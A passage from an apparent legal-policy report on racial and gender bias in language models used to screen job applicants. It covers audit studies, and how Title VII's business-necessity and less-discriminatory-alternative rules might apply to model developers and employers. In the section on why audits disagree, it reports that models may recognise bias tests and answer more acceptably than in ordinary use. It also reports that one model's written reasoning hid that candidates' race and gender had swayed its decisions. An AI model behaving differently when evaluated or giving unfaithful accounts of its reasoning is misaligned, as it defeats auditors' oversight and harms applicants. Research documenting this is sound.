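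In one study, researchers used a debiasing algorithm to weaken a pretrained model's associations between pronouns and occupations before fine-tuning it. The algorithm weakened those associations, but the fine-tuned classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognize a male surgeon's biography as a female surgeon's. Even a version with no pretraining had nearly the same pattern of errors across occupations (a correlation of 0.93), because it learned the pattern from the biographies.

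The fine-tuning data also explained most of the variation between occupations. But when Steed and colleagues removed biographies until men and women were balanced within each occupation, the pattern hardly changed. So neither a developer that debiased the model nor a deployer that balanced the number of men and women in its own data would have removed the disparity.

*On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reports the more hopeful finding that a separate round of training against bias, added before the final fine-tuning, can reduce bias in the finished classifier. Steed and colleagues consider this compatible with their own results, since in both cases later training can partly overwrite earlier training.

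These studies are most relevant to an employer that fine-tunes a model on its own past hires, because they suggest that the employer's hiring history could matter more than the developer's precautions. But the studies used small models and large fine-tuning datasets, and many deployers now prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it.

### Does bias carry over when the deployer only writes a prompt?

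A prompt does not change the model itself, so the model's biases are more likely to carry over. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple (2025) found that they do. They tested four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients". For each of 40 occupations, they measured how much more often a model picked that occupation when the pronoun was male, first from the model's raw word probabilities and then with an ordinary multiple-choice prompt. The two sets of results correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model. On a shortened version of BBQ, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.42 for nationality.

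They also compared two of the models, Mistral and Falcon, with their versions from before instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The correlation was above 0.98, so this kind of fine-tuning, unlike the kind Steed and colleagues studied, left the pattern of bias almost unchanged.

However, Sivakumar and colleagues used the same sentences and the same measure on both sides of the comparison. They did so because earlier studies had mixed different measures, but their result shows only that a model answers one question consistently. Predicting its behavior in a different task is harder. A high correlation also doesn't measure how much the size of the bias changes. In Llama 3 70B, the average bias fell from 22% to 10% when they added a prompt, although the occupations kept much the same order. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*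 (2025) adds that the studies reporting strong links mostly concern generated text, not structured decisions about people.

In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026), Abdullah X tested eight current models on such decisions, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini. He used Chilean surnames, some of which are strongly associated with the upper class. He first had each model divide 100 points of probability among more and less prestigious universities and types of school for a person with a given surname. Seven of the eight clearly gave elite surnames more high-status points than common ones. The difference was 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 62 for Gemini 3.6 Flash.

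He then had the models score 192 invented profiles for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, changing only the surname. For five models, including Gemini, the effect of an elite surname was smaller than 0.1 standard deviations, the threshold he had set in advance for an effect large enough to matter. The results for the other three were too imprecise or too close to that threshold to show whether the effect was negligible. None of the eight showed a substantial advantage for elite names.

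Across the eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on decisions was 0.2. This is weak evidence on its own, because with eight models a correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The results for individual models are better evidence. Gemini had the strongest association, but it did not affect Gemini's decisions. Each profile gave the model four clear pieces of relevant evidence, but a surname might matter more when a résumé is vague.

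### Trick tests and realistic uses

Lum and colleagues call tests like BBQ "trick tests" because their designers made them to bring out bias, not to resemble anything people do with a model. They compared three such tests with three more realistic tasks: writing a profile of an imaginary software user, a short exercise for people learning English, and a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job. They used the same three formulas to measure the link between gender and occupation in all six, and tested three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM.

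A deployer choosing among the Llama models by the trick tests would have picked the middle size, which was the least biased on all three. In the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, while a random choice would be right in about three. Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so a company that had tested its model on bedtime stories would have learned little about its bias in language exercises. Lum and colleagues conclude that each use needs its own test. They tested old models and studied pronouns in stories rather than decisions about people, but their results don't suggest that one realistic test could stand in for many uses.

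In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) tested models in a setting closer to hiring. They generated 250 résumés for a social worker's job and made four copies of each, with names typical of white, Black, Asian and Hispanic applicants. Five small language models summarized the résumés, and another language model stood in for the manager who reads the summaries and decides whom to interview.

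For every model, summaries for the four groups had almost equal scores on ROUGE, a standard quality measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Llama 2 7B had the best average, so a company might well have chosen it and reported that it was fair. But with its summaries, the simulated manager interviewed white applicants about 5% more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With summaries from Gemma 2 2B, the gap was under 2%. When Zollo and colleagues hid the names from Llama and showed them only to the simulated manager, the gap shrank considerably, so the summaries were the main cause.

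In one pair of summaries by the model Qwen 2, the Hispanic applicant's summary had the higher ROUGE score but was shorter and less warm. The simulated manager rejected him but not his white counterpart. Measures of length, tone and certain key words distinguished the models better than ROUGE did. Zollo and colleagues could choose those measures because they knew the summaries would be used for hiring. They do not claim that their simulated manager behaves like a real one, so the experiment shows how a test can miss a disparity but does not measure how large the disparity would be in an actual office.

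They also showed that a developer can change the result of a test by changing its details:

- **The prompts.** They used seven language models to write 1,000 hostile questions each about women, and put the questions to four chatbots. Llama 3 8B was the most prone to offensive answers overall, but it looked like the safest of the four when Mistral 7B wrote the questions.
- **The conversation.** Gemma 2 2B gave more toxic answers about gay people than the larger Gemma 2 9B when the hostile question came first. After a few ordinary exchanges about math or medicine, the order reversed.
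- **The sampling settings.** Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, has a setting that controls how closely it keeps to familiar images. At a low value, its pictures of women from four ethnic groups received similar scores for sexual content. At higher values, the scores for Latina women rose far above the rest.

Customers can change all three after release, so a single reported result covers only one combination. The developer may also have tried several combinations before choosing which result to publish.

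### What résumé audits have found

Karvonen and Marks began with the usual kind of test, in which a model reads a résumé with a changed name and a prompt that warns it not to discriminate. In four open models, interview rates for Black and white candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points. The researchers then kept the warnings but added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page.

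When the prompt included details from Meta's page, the gap in Mistral Small grew from 2 to 11 points, in favor of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing before they answered removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. For that test, the researchers replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with an older Claude model because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, and every gap favored Black over white candidates or women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

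Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's apparent race or gender changed, but its explanations never mentioned either, so reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the bias. Removing names would not have eliminated it, because models also favored candidates who belonged to an alumni network of Howard University or Morehouse College, both historically Black.

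Changing the model's internal activity did work. Karvonen and Marks compared this activity on texts about Black and white people, and about men and women, to find the directions in which it differed. While the model read a résumé, they moved its activity along those directions to a neutral midpoint. This kept the gaps under 2.5 points in the open models, even though they had found the directions using simple scenarios rather than résumés. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. So a correction developed without a particular employer in mind can carry over to realistic hiring prompts, at least if nobody retrains the model afterward. However, it addresses the model's response to race and gender, not the weight the model gives to neutral facts that differ between groups.

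Gao and colleagues tested more models in less realistic conditions. They gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real entry-level jobs. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, approved candidates with white-sounding names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black-sounding names, compared with a gap of 1.6 points in a recent field experiment at big American companies. The 13 later models either had no clear gap or favored Black-sounding names, by at most 3.01 points (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no clear gap by race or gender.

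They suggest that post-training pushed models past neutrality and then brought some back. That is plausible but untested, and they had only one model from before 2024. Size seems to matter as well as age, since the larger Llama 3.3 70B had almost no racial gap. Whatever the cause, an employer cannot assume that an audit of last year's model applies to this year's, even when the same company made both.

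### Why the audits disagree

*FairFund-Bench* (2026), which tests how models allocate aid money, reviews earlier bias audits and finds "mixed and contradictory results, even for the same models". Some audits that show a model one candidate at a time report discrimination against women and minorities. An audit that showed several candidates together found that models favored women but disadvantaged Black men. An employer might use either method, so both findings could be correct.

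The type of question also affects the result of a bias test. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that a decision-making task and a sentence-completion task about the same groups would lead to opposite verdicts on bias in GPT-5.4-mini. It attributes this to post-training, which it says teaches models to refuse insults but not undeserved compliments. Models refused 4 to 10 times as often to link a low caste with pollution as to link a high caste with purity. An auditor who looks only for insults would miss the bias in compliments.

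Auditors also choose different points of comparison. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to identical ones without. One version of Claude rated Black, Hispanic and white candidates all higher than the nameless résumé for some jobs, while a version of Gemini rated all three lower for an underqualified candidate. Abdullah X saw something similar in Qwen 3.7 Max, which gave lower scores when a profile included any surname. A test that only compares one name with another would miss these effects, which could matter to an employer that removes names from some applications but not others.

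Much of the disagreement over size may come from the cutoff, because moving it changes both the measured gap and the impact ratio. Suppose the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, and the model lowers group B's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation because of the names. The rows below differ only in the cutoff.

| Group A accepted | Group B accepted | Gap in percentage points | Impact ratio |
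|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 97.5% | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 46.0% | 4.0 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 8.4% | 1.6 | 0.84 |

An audit will find almost no disparity if the model accepts nearly every candidate. The gap in percentage points, which is the measure Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and Marks report, is widest when the model accepts half the candidates. But of these three cases, the impact ratio, which the four-fifths rule uses, is lowest when the employer accepts only one candidate in ten. Comparing an audit with that rule therefore requires the acceptance rates as well as the gap.

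Finally, models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. *FairFund-Bench* cites evidence that this awareness grows with a model's size, and that prompts which look like tests draw more socially acceptable answers about gender. It therefore disguises some of its items as ordinary requests for aid. A question about who is bad at math often looks like a test, but a pair of résumés that differ only in the names Emily and Lakisha does not if the model sees just one of them. This awareness would make a model appear less biased on stereotype benchmarks than it is in ordinary use.

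### What developers publish

Developers have used BBQ in their own reports. Lum and colleagues note that Google tested PaLM 2 with it, and that Anthropic tested its early Claude models and reported in 2023 that Claude 2 had improved on Claude 1. An employer choosing a screening model can learn from such a score that the developer tested for stereotypes and that the model usually avoids stereotyped answers when a question invites them. The score does not show which of two models would give the employer's applicants more equal interview rates, since even tests more elaborate than BBQ failed to predict such rankings.

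BBQ's format is part of the reason. When the text contains too little information, a model scores well by declining to choose. An employer that asks for a score out of 100 doesn't give the model that option, even when the résumé contains little information. In Abdullah X's experiment, when he let the models reply that a surname was not enough to judge someone's status, four of the eight did so every time. These included Qwen 3.7 Max and GPT-5.4 Mini, which had both clearly favored elite surnames when he required an answer.

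Published scores also cover some groups better than others. *Redirected, Not Removed* found that, in all seven models it tested, stereotyping was stronger on the subjects that existing benchmarks covered least. The paper suggests that developers work on the biases they have tests for. If so, a good average score could be most misleading for groups the tests leave out, such as members of a caste or speakers of a regional dialect.

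Anthropic's researchers have also published tests that more closely resemble real decisions, such as Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios. Marks, who works there, helped to show that a model can pass simple tests of this kind and still fail with a realistic prompt. The practical lesson for an employer is to test the prompt it will actually use. It can't take a figure for its own applicants from the published results, because its prompt and cutoff will be different and its model will probably be newer.

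In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point to the Anthropic Economic Index, which tracks how AI spreads through important sectors of the economy. A usage study like this can help establish that recruitment or lending is a common use and therefore worth testing, but it does not show which applicants the developer's customers rejected. Raman and colleagues write that researchers still know little about how a developer's choices lead to unfair outcomes later on. They call model-level tests a preliminary look, but still think a developer's general assessment is a helpful guide for companies that use its model.

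### A hazard or a disparity?

A bias test on a model is evidence that a disparity may appear in its use, and a reason to check for one. It is rarely evidence of a disparity in the legal sense, because no employer has selected anyone. The more closely the test resembles the use, the stronger the evidence. A BBQ score is weak evidence about hiring. A name-swap test with a realistic job, prompt and cutoff is much stronger, and if an employer runs it with its own prompt, the result is close to direct evidence of how that system responds to race or sex.

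A test that finds bias is also more informative than one that finds none. If a model prefers one group's names in a realistic prompt, then at least one plausible use has a problem, and an employer with a similar prompt has good reason to check for it. A model that shows no preference in the test might still show one when the prompt includes text from another company's careers page, as happened with Meta's.

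But even a perfect name-swap test would miss the effect of neutral rules like Duke Power's diploma requirement, which can disadvantage the same group whose names the model favors. Suppose a model recommends 60% of applicants with continuous employment and 20% of those with a gap in their careers. In group A, 80% of applicants have worked continuously, and in group B 40% have. The model would recommend 52% of group A and 36% of group B. Now suppose it also favors group B's names, which raises that group's rate by 3 points to 39%. The name-swap test would show a bias toward group B, but if the employer followed the recommendations, group B's impact ratio would be 0.75 (39% divided by 52%).

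Both results would be correct, and they would matter in different lawsuits. Because Title VII protects every race, a rejected applicant from group A could challenge the preference for names, and one from group B could challenge the rule about career gaps. The 2025 and 2026 audits that found models favoring Black candidates therefore do not show that Black applicants do well when employers use those models. Showing that would require counting the recommendations among real applicants, whose résumés differ in more than their names.

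An employer can do much of this before it rejects anybody. In the résumé example, it could have tried the same model, prompt and cutoff on the previous year's applicants for the same kind of job. If those applicants resembled the new ones, the employer would have found an impact ratio near 0.6 while it could still change the model, prompt or cutoff.

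## What could business necessity mean for a model with many uses?

Suppose the employer in the résumé example runs that trial, finds an impact ratio near 0.6, and uses the screen anyway. A rejected applicant from group B sues and proves the disparity. The employer must then prove that the screen is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The words "the position in question" tie the justification to one job. If the employer uses the same model to rank nurses and accountants, it needs separate evidence for each job. Even under the Office of Legal Counsel's much weaker standard, which accepts any plausible link to the job, the employer must defend a particular practice.

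A foundation model's developer has no specific job position to point to. But publishers already sell ability tests to any employer, and scoring companies sell credit scores to any lender. The rules for those general-purpose products show how far evidence from one setting can justify a decision in another.

### Evidence about one job does not cover another

The leading case on proof is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975). Albemarle ran a paper mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, and reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1964. Applicants for those jobs needed a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests, the Beta and the Wonderlic. The Beta supposedly measured nonverbal intelligence, and Duke Power had also used the Wonderlic.

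Four months before the trial, Albemarle hired an industrial psychologist to validate the tests. He spent half a day at the plant and designed a study, which plant officials carried out without him. They compared the test scores of 105 employees in ten job groups with rankings by two supervisors. The Beta scores had a statistically significant correlation with the rankings in three groups, and at least one form of the Wonderlic did in seven. But applicants had to pass both tests, and the two together had a significant correlation with the rankings in only two groups.

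The Court found four defects in the study, and a study of a résumé screen could easily repeat them.

| Defect in Albemarle's study | A similar defect in a study of a résumé screen |
|---|---|
| The tests worked for some jobs only, and nobody had analyzed what the jobs required | A developer studies sales jobs, and an employer uses the scores to hire nurses |
| Supervisors ranked workers by who "did a better job", with no further criteria | The study compares scores with recruiters' opinions of the candidates |
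| Most of the jobs were near the top of the promotion ladder | The scores pick out good senior engineers, but the employer is hiring trainees |
| The employees were experienced, and 101 of the 105 were white | The study covers current staff, whom the employer chose under older rules |

The Court held that an employer can use a test for jobs outside the study only if there are "no significant differences" between those jobs and the ones studied. Albemarle could not show this because it had not examined the jobs. The Court also warned judges to look very carefully at studies that an interested party runs shortly before a trial.

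The Court relied heavily on EEOC guidelines, but the case would keep its force even if the agency withdrew the guidelines that replaced them. In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress declared that it was codifying "job related" and "business necessity" as the Supreme Court had used those terms before *Wards Cove*.

Language models raise a difficulty that was absent in Albemarle. The Wonderlic has the same questions at every plant, so a second employer knows it is using the test from the study. A language model applies different criteria when it is given a different job advertisement, so anyone relying on a study must decide whether the screen is still the same one before asking whether the jobs are similar.

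### An early screen needs its own justification

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether fair overall results can excuse an unfair first step. A Connecticut agency gave a written exam to 48 Black and 259 white candidates for promotion to supervisor. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state had already chosen a lower pass mark, apparently to narrow the gap. It then promoted 11 of the Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of the white candidates (13.5%), and argued that these final promotion rates were a defense to any claim of disparate impact.

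Four of the Black employees who failed the exam had already worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. The Court held, five to four, that the state still had to justify the exam to them. The majority reasoned that Title VII protects individuals, so an employer can't defend wrongly shutting out one person by showing that it promoted others of the same race. The dissenters objected that the plaintiffs had proved their case with group figures from one stage, so the state should be able to answer with group figures for the whole process. That is a reasonable point about proof, but it would let an employer keep a useless exam as long as later stages offset the exam's effect on the group.

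Suppose the employer in the résumé example eventually hires 20 people from each group, which is 4% of each. Under *Teal*, the 350 group B applicants the model screened out could still challenge the ranking.

This does not mean that every part of the software needs its own justification. The exam in *Teal* was a step that candidates passed or failed. The equivalent step in the résumé example is the ranking with its cutoff, and the pretrained model is only one part of it.

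### What an employer can borrow from a test publisher

The EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) directly address tests that employers buy. The agency plans to withdraw them, but according to the National Law Review, it is an open question whether courts will still treat their validation principles as persuasive, since those principles reflect decades of research and Supreme Court precedent.

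The guidelines recognize three kinds of evidence:

- **Criterion-related validity:** data showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of the work.
- **Content validity:** data showing that the test is a representative sample of important parts of the job, such as a typing test for a typist.
- **Construct validity:** data showing that the test measures a characteristic, such as attention to detail, that matters for success in the job.

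For a language model's résumé scores, criterion-related evidence is usually the most practical, because an employer can compare scores with later job performance without knowing how the model produced them. Other kinds of evidence are harder to produce, since a résumé is not a sample of the work and it is hard to say what characteristic a score of 73 measures. But the Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items that an employer must document for a criterion-related study, and argues that Title VII does not require anything so demanding.

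Under the section reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Use of other validity studies* (2025), an employer can sometimes rely on a validity study by the test's publisher or another employer instead of running its own, though it remains responsible for complying with the guidelines. To borrow a criterion-related study, the employer needs clear evidence that the test is valid and job analyses showing that workers in the two jobs do substantially the same major tasks. The study should also examine whether the test is fair to each group that makes up a significant part of the employer's labor market. An employer that cannot feasibly investigate fairness itself may proceed provisionally with a study that lacks this evidence.

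Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an employer can't rely on an outside validity study if another factor in the study is "likely to affect validity significantly". For a language model, a different prompt or a new version could easily have that effect. Developers replace models often, so a publisher's study that would have supported the Wonderlic test for years might support a model for only a few months.

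Under the guidelines, the EEOC also never accepts a test's general reputation, name or promotional literature in place of evidence. The same goes for sellers' credentials, customers' testimonials and figures on how many employers use the test. If a developer calls its product a "talent predictor" and lists 5,000 satisfied recruiters, its customers cannot use either claim as evidence.

### Does a test that works in one job work in most jobs?

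The psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter began to challenge this job-by-job approach in the 1970s. They argued that a test can seem to work in one workplace and fail in another only because each study is small. Their method, validity generalization, pools many studies to estimate how well a kind of test predicts performance across jobs.

*Albemarle* illustrates their point. There were 105 employees in ten groups of jobs, an average of ten or eleven people per group. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant. Even if a test had a true correlation of 0.5 with performance in every job, the observed correlation would be significant in only about a third of the groups. The uneven results that troubled the Court could therefore have come largely from chance. But better statistics would not have fixed the vague rankings or the unrepresentative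 sample.

In 1998 Schmidt and Hunter estimated an average correlation of 0.51 between general mental ability and job performance, which accounts for about 26% of the variation in measured performance. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate for cognitive ability tests to 0.31, which accounts for about 10%. The disagreement is mostly about how much to adjust for missing data. Employers have performance records only for people they hired, whose scores usually vary less than those of all applicants. This weakens the correlation, so researchers adjust it upward. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier researchers had adjusted too much, and other psychologists have defended larger adjustments.

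Courts have not treated such averages as a substitute for studying the job. In *EEOC v. Atlas Paper Box* (1989), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit rejected an employer's defense of the Wonderlic test for office jobs. The employer's expert had relied on validity generalization without visiting the office or studying its jobs.

A developer could try to build a similar case for a language model by collecting scores and performance records from many employers, and the results would be useful. But it would have to pool studies that used different prompts as well as covering different jobs. The findings about human ability tests would not help, because they concern the applicant's ability, not whether a model can judge an applicant from a résumé.

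### Why borrowed credit scores are easier to check

Lenders mostly want to predict the same thing, whether a borrower will repay, so evidence from one lender is more useful to another. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B sets a standard for an "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" scoring system. To meet it, the system's maker must use data about creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, develop the system to assess creditworthiness for the lender's legitimate business interests, and validate it by accepted statistical methods. The lender must revalidate it periodically. The bureau's 2026 rule, which deleted the effects test, does not appear to have changed this standard.

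A lender can obtain such a system from someone else. If it has too few past loans to validate the system at the start, it must do so once it has enough. For example, a new credit union might use a score based on the customers of large banks. If the credit union's high scorers later default as often as its low scorers, the system no longer meets the standard for that credit union, though it may still meet it for the banks.

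This comes close to a solution for general-purpose tools, because the deployer can start with outside evidence, but only until it has its own. However, the standard exists mainly to control the use of age. The Federal Reserve (2010) explained in testimony that lenders may not use scoring systems that consider race, color, religion, national origin or sex, but may consider age in a validated system. BankersOnline's *When You Use Credit Scores* notes that systems that ignore age do not have to meet the standard, and that this made general credit bureau scores possible. The scores that lenders share most widely are therefore exempt from the duty to revalidate on each lender's own borrowers.

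Banking supervisors have asked for similar checks on other grounds. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, told managers to use scoring models "for their intended purpose" and to revalidate them regularly. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which oversees the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, goes further for one use. Its rule sets out how the two companies must validate and approve an outside company's credit score model before requiring its scores for the mortgages they buy. They assess the score itself and, separately, its effect on their business.

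All these rules depend on repayment records, which a lender has within a few years for the people it accepted. A developer cannot revalidate a résumé score in the same way until someone decides what the score should predict.

### If only the deployer has to justify its use

No court has applied business necessity to a foundation model's developer. The older rules for tests and credit scores suggest three ways of dividing the burden of proof, but no court or agency has adopted any of them for this purpose. The two that would require the developer to prove something would need a new statute or a court willing to treat the developer as an employer's agent.

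The simplest arrangement is to leave the whole burden on the deployer. This fits Title VII best, because the employer "uses" the practice and knows the position. It also matches the guidelines, which hold a buyer responsible for a test it gets from a publisher. This is less unfair to the employer than it sounds, because a criterion-related study requires no access to the model's design.

The employer often has too few hires to show that the model's scores predict performance. Suppose the scores have a true correlation of 0.3 with performance among all 1,000 applicants, about the same as Sackett and colleagues' estimate for cognitive tests. The employer interviews only the 400 with the highest scores. Their scores are closer together, so the correlation among them falls to about 0.17. If the employer hires 40 of them without looking at the scores again, a study of those 40 has about a one-in-five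 chance of finding a statistically significant relationship. The study would need roughly 260 hires to have an 80% chance.

The employer could instead score the résumés that its current staff submitted when they first applied. That is faster and would compare people at the right stage of their careers. But its old process selected those staff, which brings back one of the problems in Albemarle. Most small employers also don't have 260 people in one job.

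If ten similar employers with 40 hires each pooled their results, and the scores worked equally well for all of them, they would have better than a 90% chance of detecting the relationship. None of them has much reason to organize the pooling. The developer or a vendor serves them all and could do it more easily, but neither has to if only the deployer has the burden of proof. Each employer would then have to defend the same widely used product with too little evidence to show whether it works.

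### If the developer can point to general capability

A developer might instead defend the choices it made when building the model. Suppose it changes its post-training, and afterward the model ranks group B's résumés lower. The developer could argue that the change was necessary because it made the model better at following instructions, writing code and answering questions.

The argument for counting benefits outside hiring has some merit. A developer chooses how much text in each language to use in pretraining, and that choice affects every later use, so nobody could justify it separately for nurses, accountants and electricians. If the law ignored benefits outside hiring, a court in a hiring case could in principle condemn a choice that helped millions of other users.

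But general capability would excuse almost any disparity, because developers rarely release a version that is worse overall. Suppose a new version of the model raises the average score on 100 benchmark tasks from 80% to 84%. In résumé ranking, its scores predict job performance no better than before, and the impact ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so group B loses many interviews. The developer could still truthfully defend the new version as more capable.

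Duke Power made a similar argument, that its requirements would generally improve the workforce, and lost. *Teal* also weakens the argument. Under that decision, an employer cannot excuse a bad exam with good results elsewhere in the same promotion process, so a developer has a weak claim to excuse bad résumé rankings with better computer code.

Another flaw in the argument is that a good model can still produce invalid scores. A model that passes a nursing exam may still be unable to predict from 500 résumés which applicants will be good nurses. Only data about nurses' job performance can show whether its predictions are accurate.

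European courts could handle the developer's argument somewhat better, because they could accept that a gain in capability is real and still find it too small to justify the disadvantage. American courts do not weigh the gain against the disadvantage in this way, so a broad definition of necessity would do more harm in the United States. A developer could avoid this objection by showing that its design choice improved predictions in the kind of job at issue, but it would then be justifying a particular use of the model.

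### If the developer answers for the uses it advertises or can foresee

The remaining possibility is to require the developer to justify particular uses that it promoted or should have expected. This is easier to apply to the uses it promoted. A developer that sells a template for ranking job applicants should have evidence that the scores are good for that purpose, and under the guidelines' approach, its advertising would not count as evidence.

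Foreseeable uses are harder because there are so many of them. A company that releases a capable language model can predict that somebody will use it to rank applicants, grade essays, choose tenants and select players for a football team. It could never finish validating the model for every use it can predict. A workable rule would therefore need a theory of foreseeability, which business necessity law doesn't supply.

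Product liability law offers a starting point because it often requires manufacturers to consider reasonably foreseeable uses, including some they did not intend, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. But a chair maker can learn most of what it needs by testing the chair with a heavy weight, whereas a developer can't meaningfully test a model for hiring without knowing something about the job and the applicants.

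A sensible way to define a foreseen use is by a family of jobs, such as customer service jobs at large employers, where many people do similar work and employers already measure performance. Hiring in general is foreseeable but too broad, because after *Albemarle* a study of it can't justify using the model for a particular job. Ranking applicants for night supervisor at a warehouse in Ohio is specific enough to validate, but no developer could have foreseen it. A developer could validate its model's scores for a family of jobs, and an employer could then rely on that study if its own job analysis showed substantially the same tasks, as it can now with a test publisher's study.

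The rule would also have to specify what the developer should have known. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its duties by not finding out what its customers do. An objective standard, based on what a reasonable developer would learn from public reports and ordinary contact with customers, would remove that incentive. The standard might have to change over time, because a use that was obscure at release can be common a year later. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond to new uses as they emerge. If it has released the model for anyone to download, it can publish a new study or a warning, but it cannot change the copies that employers already have.

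If a developer's terms of use ban hiring uses, it would make sense for its duties to depend on how well the ban works. Developers could add a ban and go on selling to employers if the ban alone were a complete defense. But if bans counted for nothing, a developer that detected and closed such accounts would have the same duties as one that ignored them. For the same reason, a developer should have less to prove about rare uses than about common ones, at least where the decisions are of similar importance.

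Even a good theory of foreseeability would not let the developer fully justify a customer's decision. The developer could show that a model, a prompt and a scoring method predict performance in a family of jobs, but not that one employer's job belongs to that family or why that employer stopped at 400 interviews.

### The evidence for the résumé screen

In the résumé example, the employer is a defendant under Title VII in all three arrangements, so it always needs evidence about the job it is filling. The arrangements differ in how much the developer has to contribute.

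| Who justifies what | Evidence the employer needs | Evidence the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The deployer alone justifies its use | An analysis of the job; the scores and later performance of people in it; results for each group; a reason for the cutoff | None |
| The developer justifies a design choice by general capability | The same | Benchmark results with and without the design choice |
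| The developer justifies advertised and foreseeable uses | The same, or the developer's study and a job analysis showing that it applies | A study of that kind of job, with measured performance, results for each group, and the exact prompt and model version |

The employer probably has the clearest reason for its cutoff, because if it has only enough staff for 400 interviews, it cannot interview all 1,000 people. This explains why it needed some way to choose among them, but it does not show that the model's ranking was job-related, and *Albemarle* requires evidence that it was. The employer should also record the prompt, the model version and every score, because it may have to reconstruct the ranking after the developer has retired the model.

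Benchmark results would add almost nothing to the employer's defense. If the employer is hiring for customer service and the developer has published a sound study of such jobs, the employer could combine that study with its own job analysis, keep the same prompt and model version, and compare the scores with new hires' performance as records build up. If it is hiring electricians, that study probably won't apply, and the employer would have only the data from its 40 hires.

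## What counts as a less discriminatory alternative to a foundation model, and who must look for it?

Even if the employer in the résumé example proves that its screen is job-related, the rejected applicant can win at the third step by showing a less discriminatory alternative (LDA), such as another prompt or another model. Research on ordinary prediction models suggests that such an alternative usually exists, but it assumes one task and one measure of success. A foundation model has no set task or measure of success until somebody uses it, and a change that narrows a disparity in one use may widen it in another.

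### Equal accuracy, different disparities

Suppose a bank must approve or reject 50 men and 50 women for loans, and 25 people in each group would repay. It can choose between two models that are both 80% accurate, each making 20 mistakes. The first model's mistakes are to approve ten men who would not repay and reject ten women who would. It therefore approves 35 men and 15 women, an impact ratio of 0.43. The second model makes ten mistakes in each group, half of them wrongful approvals and half wrongful rejections, so it approves 25 men and 25 women, a ratio of 1.0.

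This is an example of model multiplicity, in which many models perform equally well on a task but treat individuals and groups differently. Training usually involves chance, such as in the order in which a model processes its data, so repeating it produces a somewhat different model. Changing the input variables or settings produces more variety. The variety is limited when models make few mistakes, because there are then fewer mistakes that could be shifted from some people to others.

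Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) conclude in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less of it almost always exists. A company that looks only for accuracy is unlikely to find that model, and a plaintiff is even less likely to, because she lacks the data, computing power and expertise. Black and colleagues therefore argue that companies that develop or deploy predictive models for employment, credit or housing should have a legal duty to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory algorithms.

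The duty would change the second step of a disparate impact case. To prove business necessity, the employer would have to show both that its model works and that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives. The reasoning is that a disparity isn't necessary if the employer could have avoided it without losing accuracy. The third step would stay the same, so a plaintiff could still point to an alternative the employer missed.

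Some precedent makes the employer responsible for ruling out alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required an employer to show that no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. In *Albemarle*, the Supreme Court later said that the plaintiff must show an alternative, but it did not expressly reject *Lorillard*. Under the 1978 selection guidelines, an employer that validates a test should also look for alternatives. In *EEOC v. Dial* (2006), another appeals court again put the burden of ruling out alternatives on the employer, which had used a strength test that far fewer women than men passed.

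The text of the 1991 statute is an obstacle to requiring employers to search for alternatives, because it lists the plaintiff's proof of an alternative as a separate route to liability. If employers had to rule out alternatives at the second step, that proof, which comes at the third, would matter much less. The longer law review version, *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), acknowledges that no court had yet addressed such a duty. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also weighs against it. European courts already place this burden on the employer, and it makes practical sense to assign the search to whoever can do it most cheaply. But an American employer that can validate its model has no settled duty to search.

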